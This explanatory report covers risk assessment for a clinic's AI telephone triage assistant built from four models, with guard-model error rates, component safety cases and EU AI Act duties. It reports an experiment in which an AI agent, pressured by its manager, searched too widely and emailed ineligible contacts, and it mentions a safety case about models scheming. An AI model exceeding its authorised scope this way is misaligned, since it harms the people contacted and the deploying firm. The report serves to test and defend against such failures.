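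Across the 24 possible orders of the roles, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% with a small Llama model (3 billion weights) and from 71.5% to 93.2% with a larger one (70 billion weights). The rate was generally lowest when the risk manager went first. The large models agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error, so the later roles provided hardly any check on the first.

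In another arrangement, the four roles judged each application separately and a fifth copy of the model made the final decision. The order of the roles no longer mattered, but the small model approved 98.3% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. The larger model approved 81.7% and still distinguished between good and bad risks.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that arrangement matters and that model size does not fix the problem. Their results support only part of this, because the larger model cut the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates from 59 points to about 22 and also avoided approving nearly everyone. The models are old, the applications were artificial, and the researchers deliberately gave the roles conflicting priorities. Still, a 22-point difference from order alone is too large for a lender to ignore.

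The clinic can't put its guard before its speech recogniser, but it has similar choices, such as whether to show the guard the language model's reasoning along with the draft. The reasoning might help the guard interpret the draft, or it might make the guard more likely to approve it. The clinic can find out by running the same cases with and without the reasoning.

### Lessons from other industries

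Multiplying failure rates works best for parts that wear out at random. Khlaaf explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur under the same conditions. If the speech recogniser handles slurred speech poorly, a stroke patient who rings back will probably be misheard again, so an average error rate of 1% probably understates the risk to that patient.

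Accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a review of disasters in aviation, medicine and other fields, and warns against relying on a manufacturer's claim that a component seldom fails. Evidence from one system also may not apply to another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

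Other industries have ways to reuse a component without assuming that its safety carries over. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, give three examples:

- Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, a compliant component comes with a safety manual.
- Under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, a supplier can develop a part without knowing which vehicle will use it, but has to state the assumptions it made about that vehicle.
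- Under EN 50129, a European railway standard, a supplier lists the conditions under which its safety claims apply.

Barrett and colleagues want AI suppliers to do something similar by writing component safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A component safety case would cover one model, for customers who build it into something else. It would state the conditions under which each claim holds and what the customer must do to meet them. It would also describe the model's known failure modes and identify the exact version the supplier tested.

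The proposal came out of a 12-week exercise in which a small team acted as an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code. The team tried to reuse Google DeepMind's published safety case, an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own). The safety case covered use inside Google and relied partly on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the robotics company's limit was $10 million. The case also had unresolved flaws that its authors and reviewers had identified. The team designed its own controls and changed its decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to invest in more evidence.

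This exercise gives an example of a good-faith safety argument that a customer could not reuse. It was one exercise with an invented company, so it can't show that component safety cases would prevent accidents.

### What a component safety case could tell the clinic

If all four suppliers provided such documents, the clinic might receive claims like these, again with invented figures:

| Component | Claim | Condition | What the clinic must do |
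|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Drops a "not" in at most 1% of calls | Adults with clear speech on an ordinary phone line | Make other arrangements for everyone else |
| Retrieval model | Ranks the right passage first for 98% of queries | The same version processed the queries and the passages | Recompute the passages after every update |
| Language model | Adds unsupported advice to at most 0.5% of replies | The transcript is accurate and the passage relevant | Measure how often both are true |
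| Guard model | Catches 90% of unsafe drafts | The transcript is accurate | Find another way to catch misheard words |

The clinic can compare the claims with the conditions and spot the problem of the missing "not" before it takes any calls. The guard's figure depends on an accurate transcript, which the recogniser's supplier does not promise for every call.

Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has a guarantee that holds under certain assumptions, and whoever combines the components must show that the other parts satisfy those assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which guarantees for separate modules can be combined into one guarantee for the whole system. This result is compatible with Spera's theorem, which rules out relying on component checks alone but allows a proof that also covers how the components interact.

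Such proofs will be difficult for the triage line, because nobody can list everything a frightened caller might say, and the claims in the table are frequencies measured on particular samples, not certainties. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for stronger theories of how uncertainty passes from one component to the next. It also says written conditions have a more immediate benefit, since someone who replaces a model needs to recheck only the claims that depended on it.

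Barrett and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide component safety cases. Until they do, the clinic can use the suppliers' documents and its own tests to fill in the table. Any condition it can't confirm is a good place to start testing the whole system.

### What a system-level test must cover

A system-level test runs the assembled assistant in its intended use. It should start with sound on the clinic's real phone line and end with what happens to the caller. Whoever marks the results has to listen to the recordings, because a nurse who read only the transcripts would approve the advice about the baby, and the test would miss the same errors as the guard.

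Given the failures described above, deployers have reason to test the interfaces between components, the failures those components share, their combined permissions, and the caller's whole interaction with the system.

To test the interfaces, the clinic should save what each component sends and what the next one receives. It can play the same conversation with and without noise and compare the advice, as Jiang and colleagues did. The recordings should include details that change the right answer, such as negations, doses and times. If the advice changes, the clinic can use the saved messages to find where the meaning was lost. In each test, it should also check that the right protocol passage reached the language model, because the model can give a fluent answer even when the search has failed.

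To assess shared failures, the clinic needs to know how often the guard catches the other components' actual mistakes. Waiting for 30 dropped negations would take about 3,000 calls at the rate in the example, so a tester can instead delete the "not" from 30 transcripts and pass them to the language model and the guard. If the guard catches none, its true success rate on errors like these is almost certainly below 10%, whatever it scored in its supplier's tests. Paul and Nandy used the same approach on a test system with six components, deliberately triggering each of their 23 failure modes. Without special protection, a failure spread to 3.8 components on average.

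The clinic should check the assistant's permissions both by calculation and by trying to break in. It should list everything the assistant can read, change or send, including through accounts shared with other software, and work out the closure of the whole list. Someone should then call, posing as a stranger, and try to get a patient's results. The calculation can cover more combinations than anyone has time to try, but it may miss an unwritten rule that the caller could discover.

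Testing full journeys reveals problems that don't belong to any one component, such as the overloaded nurses' line on the clinic's list of risks. Suppose 120 people call each hour on a Monday morning and the guard sends 10% of them to nurses, who can handle eight an hour. The queue grows by four people an hour. After three hours, 12 people are waiting, and the next caller sent to the nurses will wait an hour and a half. All four models may be working as their suppliers promised. The clinic can find this problem only by testing with a realistic number of calls and following the blocked ones until a nurse answers.

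Testers should also hang up halfway through, correct an earlier answer, call on behalf of a child, and call back when the symptoms get worse. Afterwards, they should say what they think the assistant told them to do, because correct advice helps little if the caller misunderstands it.

The clinic will have to repeat some of these tests after every change. If it has written down which claims depend on which conditions, it can limit the detailed tests to the parts a change affects. It should still run a few complete calls after every change, including routine maintenance such as rebuilding an index, which was all the company had done before its system gave bad answers for nine days.

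## Reducing the risks and checking that the measures work

After testing the assembled assistant, the clinic will have a list of specific failures, such as misheard negations, invented advice and a patient's results released to a stranger. It then has to choose a measure against each failure and test again, because the measure may not work or may cause new problems.

### Measures a deployer controls

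| Measure | On the triage line | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a component | Switch to a speech recogniser that drops fewer negations | Play the same noisy recordings through both |
| Narrow the use | Send every call about a baby straight to a nurse | Have testers mention a baby late or indirectly, and count how many stay with the assistant |
| Restrict data and tools | Give the assistant access only to the caller's own file | Try to open somebody else's |
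| Write precise instructions | Tell the language model to ask about breathing before it suggests home care | Count the test calls in which it asks |
| Add a guardrail | Block drafts that the protocols don't support | Run both good and bad drafts through it |
| Require human review | Have a nurse approve any advice about medicines | Slip in some wrong drafts and count how many the nurse approves |
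| Obtain missing information | Ask how long the supplier keeps transcripts | Get the answer in writing and compare it with the contract |

Some of these measures depend much more than others on a model behaving well. If the clinic's software can't open other patients' files, no caller can talk the assistant into reading from them. An instruction not to open them would probably work most of the time, but a persistent caller might get around it. The clinic should therefore restrict access wherever it can, and use instructions only for what software can't easily enforce, such as which question to ask next.

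Human review can also be less effective than it sounds, because a nurse who has approved 200 correct drafts in a row may not read the next one closely. An answer from a supplier doesn't reduce a risk by itself, but the clinic may need it to decide what else to do.

### From a risk to a tested measure

The Usage Governance Advisor recommends guardrails, which software runs automatically, and manual actions. Daly and colleagues link each risk in their database to guardrails that might reduce it, much as they link risks to benchmarks. The system can run a benchmark on a model alone and then repeat it with a guardrail filtering the replies, so the user can see how much the guardrail is likely to help before deploying it.

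The clinic can do the same with 300 drafts, half of which its nurses consider unsafe. It should count how many safe drafts the guardrail blocks, as well as how many unsafe ones.

People write the Advisor's manual actions, and some are simple. If nobody has disclosed the copyright status of the training data, the action is to find it out. Others take several steps. When a supplier hasn't demonstrated a model's limitations, the Advisor recommends the following:

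1. Ask the supplier to demonstrate them.
2. Work out whether they affect the output in the intended use.
3. Add guardrails.
4. Assess the output again.
5. If the result is still unsatisfactory, reconsider using the model for this purpose.

The clinic might ask how well the speech recogniser handles slurred speech, test it on recordings of stroke patients, and find that no filter can restore the words it misses. The clinic would then reach the fifth step and have to find another way to handle calls with slurred speech.

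The Advisor lets a user mark a risk as resolved only after the guardrail has run or somebody has carried out the action, and somebody has documented and assessed what was done. This is a good rule, since otherwise a team could close a risk after buying a filter but before using it. Some risk remains even after it is marked "resolved", so the clinic should write the remaining failure rate next to it. Daly and colleagues advise users to test the recommended actions in their own setting, and report no trial of how well the recommendations work.

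According to *AI Risk Atlas*, the open-source toolkit developed from the Advisor also suggests both automatic detectors, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, and actions to take. Many of these actions come from NIST's risk management framework.

### How guard models classify text

Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard are language models that their makers have trained further to check text for risks. The deployer's software sends the model text and a description of what to look for. Llama Guard returns "safe" or "unsafe", while Granite Guardian returns "yes" if the risk is present and "no" if it isn't.

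IBM's documentation lists the risks that Granite Guardian can look for, including violence, profanity and attempts to manipulate a model. For systems that retrieve documents, the guard can also check whether the passage is relevant to the question, whether the passage supports the reply, and whether the reply answers the question. In one example, the passage dates a film's first showing to 16 July 1964, but the reply gives 24 December 1922, the birth date of the man who showed it. The guard outputs "yes" to flag the unsupported claim. The clinic needs this kind of check to catch invented advice.

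A deployer can also write its own criterion, such as "the reply suggests home care although nobody has asked about breathing". IBM warns that custom criteria need testing and that it trained and tested the guard only in English. In an optional mode, the guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which might help a nurse but would keep the caller waiting.

Behind the one-word answer is a probability. The guard assigns a probability to each word it could produce, and software can compare the two that matter:

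risk score = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

If the guard gives "yes" a probability of 0.24 and "no" a probability of 0.56, the risk score is 0.3. A deployer that blocks drafts scoring above 0.5 would let this one through, but a deployer with a threshold of 0.25 would block it. *Granite Guardian* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, explains that deployers can set this threshold themselves. A lower threshold catches more bad drafts but also blocks more good ones.

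*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, measures this trade-off for Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba with a middle label, "controversial". When the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe, the larger version's false alarm rate on ordinary questions rose from 0.02% to 0.16%. Its average F1 on six tests of recognising harmful questions rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but its F1 on one of the six fell from 0.80 to 0.68.

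Ant Group's own guard reads the language model's internal calculations while the model is writing, which adds less than 0.5% to the time per word. The clinic can't use this guard with its current language model, because the guard needs access to the model's weights and the clinic has only an API.

### False alarms and missed harms

The error rates most relevant to the clinic come from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which tested guards on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 messages, assuming 50 are harmful.

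| Guard | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Harmful messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion weights | 98.6% | 7.4% | 0.7 | 736 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 98.5% | 5.3% | 0.8 | 527 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 3 billion | about 97% | 3.8% | about 1.5 | 378 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% | 27 | 20 |

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gives a formula for choosing between guards like these:

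cost = (1 − *π*) × (false-alarm rate) + *π* × *λ* × (miss rate)

Here *π* is the share of messages that are harmful, and *λ* is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. With *π* at 0.5%, Llama Guard is a better choice than OpenAI's service if one miss is worse than about 27 false alarms. A doctor would probably accept that trade. But Llama Guard also produces about 360 more false alarms than Granite Guardian and prevents at most one extra miss, which is much harder to justify on a line where every false alarm sends a caller to a nurse. In the earlier example, the clinic's nurses could take eight of the 120 calls an hour. A false-alarm rate of 7.4% would send them nearly nine an hour from false alarms alone.

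These guards screened questions, whereas the clinic's guard screens the assistant's drafts, so the clinic can't assume the same rates will apply. The rates also vary widely with the material. Ant Group's researchers found that the larger version of Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion weights, wrongly blocked only 0.06% of ordinary questions about maths, programming and general knowledge. Hu tested the same model on items from six safety benchmarks, including some that sound harmful but are not. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless items and missed 34.5% of the harmful ones. The 9-billion-weight version of ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items, partly because its makers designed it for only four kinds of harm.

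Everyday conversation seems to fall between the easy and difficult ends. *PGuard* (2026) reports that several versions of a new guard blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text questions from real users. A triage line probably belongs at the difficult end, since its callers routinely mention overdoses, bleeding and genitals for legitimate reasons.

A deployer can reduce errors by sending only the uncertain cases to a person. Hu tested this with general language models acting as guards. When people reviewed the half of the items about which Google's Gemma 2 was least confident, the error rate on the other half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% for all items. For OLMo 2, the error rate fell only from about 32% to 25%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence. The clinic can't send half of its calls to nurses, but it could lower the threshold for sending a call at quiet times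 and raise it when the queue is long, provided it has tested both settings.

The nurse who takes a blocked call may not learn much from the guard model about what was wrong. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 guard models could identify the words behind each verdict. The best one reached an F1 of only 12% to 15% against the reference passages, although its verdicts scored between 84% and 88%. The nurse should therefore get the whole draft and the recording.

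### An agent under pressure from its manager

A guard model screens text, but some harms come from a system's actions. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested an AI agent in a simulated Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and no security team. The agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 of the firm's 415 invented contacts met all three conditions.

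In one setup, the agent's standing instructions included the three conditions. In the other, they said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. In both, a simulated manager sent the same six increasingly impatient messages about the low number of recipients, such as "I need a serious number by end of day". The manager never gave permission to contact anyone else. Both setups used the same model and data, and Voroshilov ran each one 15 times.

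| Setup | Runs in which the agent searched too widely | Runs in which it contacted ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Limits written down | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Limits not written down | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| All four controls | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The difference between 4 and 13 runs is unlikely to be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 400 experiments. The agent with written limits broke them less often under less pressure, in 2 of 15 runs when the manager sent only three messages.

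In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, 206 of whom were ineligible. Voroshilov reports that 94% of the recipients had not demonstrably agreed to marketing, but the paper's own count is 131 people, or 60%. The 94% seems to be the share who failed at least one of the three conditions. Either figure would be serious for the firm, because marketing to people without their consent is a criminal offence in Hong Kong.

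The four controls were simple:

- The agent's software repeated the authorised purpose at every turn.
- The contact search returned only eligible people.
- A log recorded what the agent was allowed to do and what it did.
- A check before each email refused ineligible recipients.

With all four controls in place, the agent contacted no ineligible people and reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of the 15 runs. Voroshilov then removed some of them. Without the restricted search, the agent searched too widely in 11 runs but never tried to email the extra people. With only the log and the final check, it tried to email ineligible people between two and twelve times per run, and the check stopped every attempt. These runs took about twice as many steps, and in two of them the agent reached nobody.

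Voroshilov concludes that each control is sufficient by itself, but the results don't support this. The log did not change the agent's behaviour, the restricted search was never tested alone, and written limits alone failed in 4 of 15 runs. The evidence is strongest for the final check, which worked when the agent was actively trying to send the emails. Even so, zero failures in 15 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 18%.

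The study covers one invented firm and one task. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, judged the breaches alone, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. The study tested the controls only on DeepSeek's chat model. A second model, GPT-4o, also contacted ineligible people when its limits were missing, but in just two runs that stopped early. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can fail in this way and that cheap controls can stop it, but it can't show how often this happens in real firms.

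It also shows a weakness in human review. Every email contained correct figures and suitable wording, so a compliance officer who read them one by one would have approved them all. To catch the problem, the officer would have needed the list of recipients and the rules for choosing them. Similarly, if the clinic lets its assistant send test results by text, a nurse who checks only the wording of each message won't notice that it is going to a stranger's phone. The software should compare the number with the patient's file before sending a message, and block any number changed during the same call.

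### From initial to residual risk on the triage line

Suppose, again with invented figures, that in 10,000 calls the clinic's assistant gives unsafe advice 100 times because the recogniser dropped a "not" and 50 times because the language model added something that isn't in the protocols.

The clinic starts by limiting what the system handles, sending calls about babies and chest pain straight to a nurse. These make up only 5% of calls, but crying and breathlessness make them hard to transcribe, so they account for 20 of the 100 misheard calls and 10 of the 50 with invented advice.

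Next, the clinic changes the instructions so that the assistant repeats the important symptoms and asks the caller to confirm them. A father who hears "your son is drinking normally, is that right?" can correct the mistake. In the clinic's trial, callers correct 80% of such errors and miss the others because they say yes without really listening.

Finally, it adds the guard, which catches 80% of the invented advice in the clinic's own tests, compared with 90% in the supplier's. The guard can't detect a misheard word when the transcript, the protocol and the draft all agree. It also blocks 4% of good drafts.

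| Measures in place | Unsafe advice from misheard words | Unsafe advice that the model invented | Calls to nurses in a peak hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Narrower use | 80 | 40 | 6 |
| Repeated symptoms as well | 16 | 40 | 6 |
| Guard as well | 16 | 8 | 11 |

The measures cut unsafe calls from 150 to 24 per 10,000. They also send 11 callers an hour to nurses who can handle eight, so the clinic has to add staff on Monday mornings to keep the backlog from creating a new danger.

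Whether 24 is acceptable depends on what happens to those callers. At 400 calls a day, the clinic could expect to give unsafe advice about once a day. A doctor might accept this if the usual result were an unnecessary appointment, but the assistant would tell some of these callers that they can safely stay at home. The doctor could insist that the assistant never recommend home care and instead offer a call from a nurse later that day. Most of the remaining errors would delay care rather than leave someone without it. This would make the assistant less useful, and the clinic might decide it is no longer worth the money.

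The clinic should record who accepted the remaining risk, which figures they relied on, and what conditions they set. The extra nurse is one of those conditions, so the decision no longer holds if that nurse leaves.

### GAF-Guard

The clinic's test results describe the assistant as it was before launch. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM software that continues the assessment after launch. The software uses several AI agents built on the open-source risk toolkit.

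Before launch, one agent fills in a questionnaire from the description of the intended use, and another uses the answers to list the risks. A person corrects the answers and the list. After launch, Granite Guardian checks users' messages and the model's replies for those risks, while a drift monitor checks whether the messages still fit the intended use. If either finds a problem, another agent notifies the people in charge.

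The best version of the drift monitor has a language model rate, from 0 to 10, how well each message fits the intended use. The monitor keeps a running average of these ratings and raises an alert when the average crosses a limit the user sets, so one strange message need not trigger an alert. On the triage line, the monitor might detect that more and more callers want repeat prescriptions, a type of request the clinic never tested.

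The researchers tested four methods on artificial messages, some about software development and some not. The rating method classified 86% of them correctly, compared with 83% for a model given examples generated for the particular use and 66% for one given fixed examples. A model given no examples classified every message as relevant, which makes it useless as a monitor.

They also tested whether the agents would carry out the whole process reliably. They used ten recorded workflows for handling customer complaints and had a language model compare the agents' results with the correct ones. The agents succeeded 92% of the time on a single attempt and 87% of the time on three attempts in a row.

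This doesn't show that GAF-Guard catches incidents in a working system, since there were only ten sequences and the drift messages were artificial. The researchers acknowledge that the software isn't guaranteed to find every risk and has no separate monitor for the guardrails themselves. A guard that has stopped working could therefore be mistaken for one that has nothing to block. The clinic can easily check for this by sending its guard a few known bad drafts every morning.

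In GAF-Guard, "drift" means a change in what users ask. If the language model's supplier updated the model and it began to answer the same questions differently, the drift monitor would not detect the change.

### When a supplier changes a model

Deployers can pin a version, which means setting their software to use one exact version of a model instead of the latest. The clinic can pin its three downloaded models by keeping the files and checking their hashes. It can ask for a dated version of the language model if the supplier offers one, but the supplier may still change the filters around the model or retire that version.

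Newer versions of a safety filter aren't reliably better at a given job. Wu and colleagues tested successive versions of Llama Guard on 1,993 questions in English and Chinese, many of which used tricks to get round safeguards. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 66.5%, compared with 73.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. Most of the drop was in Chinese, where the score fell from 73.3% to 57.4%. In English it fell from 73.1% to 69.1%, so a deployer that tested only in English would have underestimated the drop. The type of error also changed, from mostly false alarms in Llama Guard 2 to mostly missed harmful text in the two later models. A clinic that moved from version 2 to version 3 might welcome a shorter review queue for its nurses without realising that the filter was missing more harmful text.

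An update can also improve one check and weaken another. Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, lists results for two versions of Granite Guardian. From version 3.3 to version 4.1, which IBM released in April 2026, the F1 score for spotting unsafe content fell from 0.81 to 0.79, while accuracy at spotting faulty requests to other software rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The clinic uses its guard to check content, so it has no obvious reason to rush the update, though the drop in F1 is small and might not matter in practice. Suppliers steer users towards new versions. The model card for IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, for example, has a notice that version 3.3 is available.

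The clinic can detect unannounced changes by replaying a fixed set of calls every week and comparing the advice with last week's. Some replies will differ by chance, so a nurse should review only the calls where the recommended level of care has changed. With 200 calls, the clinic will almost certainly notice an update that alters the recommendation in 5% of cases. If the update alters only 1%, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 calls will be affected. The set should therefore include extra examples of rare but dangerous cases.

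The clinic should also have a second language model that has passed the same tests. When a supplier retires a model at short notice, a deployer without a replacement has to choose between switching the system off and using one it hasn't tested.

Weekly replays won't catch everything, so the clinic also needs an incident log. Each entry should include the recording, the version of every model, what each component passed to the next, the advice, and what happened to the patient. The log should also cover near misses, such as a caller who ignored bad advice and went to hospital. In Voroshilov's runs without controls, the firm would have had emails that looked correct but no record of how the agent had chosen the recipients.

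Some events call for more than the weekly replay:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new language model or new instructions | The language model alone, the guard on the new drafts, and complete calls |
| A new guard or threshold | Good and bad drafts, and the length of the nurses' queue |
| Revised protocols | Whether the right passages come back, and complete calls |
| A serious incident | The same call, similar calls, and any risk marked as resolved that the incident contradicts |
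| A new task, such as repeat prescriptions | Everything, starting with the list of risks |

A change of use can be easy to miss because it can happen without any change to the software. If a neighbouring practice closes and its patients start to call the clinic, many callers may suddenly speak little English, but the guard's supplier trained and tested it only in English. The models, instructions and threshold would be the same as before, but the clinic's test results would no longer show how well the system works for its current callers.

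## What the law requires of deployers and suppliers

If the clinic is in the European Union, it will have a legal duty to do much of the work described so far, including testing the assistant against limits set in advance and keeping logs. The main law is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the amended articles in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

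### Provider, deployer or both

Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops a system, or has somebody develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. The clinic combined four models into a triage line that it runs under its own name, so it is probably both a provider and a deployer. The clinic trained none of the models, but the Act's term "downstream provider" covers organisations that build systems around other companies' models. The language model's supplier is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, so it has different duties.

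The law requires the most of providers of high-risk systems. They must identify foreseeable risks, test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also explain in their technical documentation how they used or modified other companies' pre-trained systems and how the components feed into one another, so a good model card for each component is not enough.

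A clinic that buys a finished triage product usually remains a deployer. Under Article 25, it takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which means making a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.
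- It gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

Changing the purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident. A practice manager who instructs a general office chatbot to sort urgent callers from routine ones may make the clinic the provider of a high-risk system.

### Whether the triage line is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. The clinic's number is not an emergency line, but the assistant decides who should call an ambulance, so it probably counts as high-risk.

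The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The May draft is not binding, and the final version may differ. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) covers the medical examples. Under the draft, software that decides the order in which an emergency department sees patients is high-risk, and a chatbot that judges the urgency of mental health crises could be. Software that only manages appointments or transcribes emergency calls is not.

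The clinic can't use that last example to exempt its speech recogniser, because the European Commission treats AI systems that together materially influence a decision about a person as one system. This approach fits the evidence that components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. Human review doesn't change the classification either, so the clinic can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a nurse approve the advice. It might avoid them by narrowing the assistant's job, because Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption has to document its reasons and register the system.

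The triage line may also be a medical device. Osborne Clarke explains that triage software which gives clinical guidance for individual patients is likely to meet the EU's definition of medical device software, and that medical-device law then applies alongside the AI Act. Medical-device law requires an independent assessor for all devices except some in the lowest-risk class. The Omnibus did not postpone that law, so the clinic should get specialist advice before it takes its first call. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the AI Act's duties can be lighter because product laws already give equivalent protection.

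### What applies now and what comes later

According to Cooley (2026), another law firm, the Omnibus moved the main deadlines because the technical standards companies need in order to show compliance were not ready. The table lists the new dates and the duties already in force.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Help staff understand AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026 |
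| Document general-purpose models (Article 53) | Model suppliers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | System providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic audio, images and text so that software can detect them (Article 50) | System providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| High-risk duties for most stand-alone systems, including triage | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
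| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The clinic therefore already has to make sure callers know from the start that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It may not be obvious with a good synthetic voice. The clinic may also have to mark the assistant's speech as artificial. Articles 25 to 27 do not bind the clinic yet.

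A high-risk system that is in service before its deadline is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic that launches its line in early 2027 might qualify, but it could lose the exemption if the language model's supplier retires the tested version a year later, because the replacement might count as a significant change.

Public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030. That date appears in the Act's paragraph on systems already in use, although Cooley lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general. A public clinic that launches a new line in 2028 therefore may not have until 2030 to comply.

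### Deployers' duties under Articles 26 and 27

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system has to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people with enough authority. It has to check that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must immediately report any serious incident, such as a death. It also has to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

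Some of these duties are circular for a clinic that built its own system, because the clinic writes the instructions it has to follow and is the provider it has to inform. Article 26 does not mention component suppliers, so it does not require the clinic to tell the language model's supplier about a dangerous reply. The clinic should do so anyway, because the supplier may be the only one able to correct the model and warn other customers.

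Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A publicly funded clinic would probably have to do this assessment, while a clinic with only private patients might not.

The assessment describes how and how often the clinic will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm each group might suffer. It also covers human oversight and what the clinic will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The clinic must complete the assessment before first use, send the results to the authorities, and update it when something changes. Since the Omnibus, the clinic can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. A clinic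 that has tested its speech recogniser on different accents and ages will already have some of the evidence.

### What suppliers have to tell their customers

Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give information to organisations that intend to build systems on them. The information has to provide a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help those organisations meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content:

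- the tasks the model is for, and the supplier's usage policy
- the release date, licence, architecture and number of weights
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means of integrating the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the supplier selected and cleaned them

Suppliers must record how they tested a model and what they found, but they have to share this record only with the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request. Test results are not on the list of information they must give the clinic. The clinic could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing how often the model invents advice, but the supplier might reply that a general warning is enough. Article 53 is therefore most useful for finding out how a model was made, which the clinic can't learn by testing, although suppliers may still protect trade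 secrets. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine suppliers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppliers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation for customers or authorities, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. The clinic's speech recogniser and retrieval model each do one narrow job, so they are probably not general-purpose models, and Article 53 would not apply to them.

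Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a component to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. This requirement also exempts free and open-source components, except general-purpose models. The clinic might therefore be able to demand an agreement only from the language model's supplier, and it could end up using its other three models with patients without a commitment from anyone.

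A different rule applies when an organisation becomes a provider by rebranding, modifying or repurposing somebody else's finished system. The original provider then has to cooperate with the new one. The Omnibus specifies that this includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, which is close to what a component safety case would contain. But the original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so suppliers have a good reason to include that prohibition in their terms.

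In the draft guidelines, the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or advertising promote them. A company that advertises its chatbot to emergency departments could therefore itself be the provider of a high-risk system, even if its terms exclude that use.

### American guidance and state law

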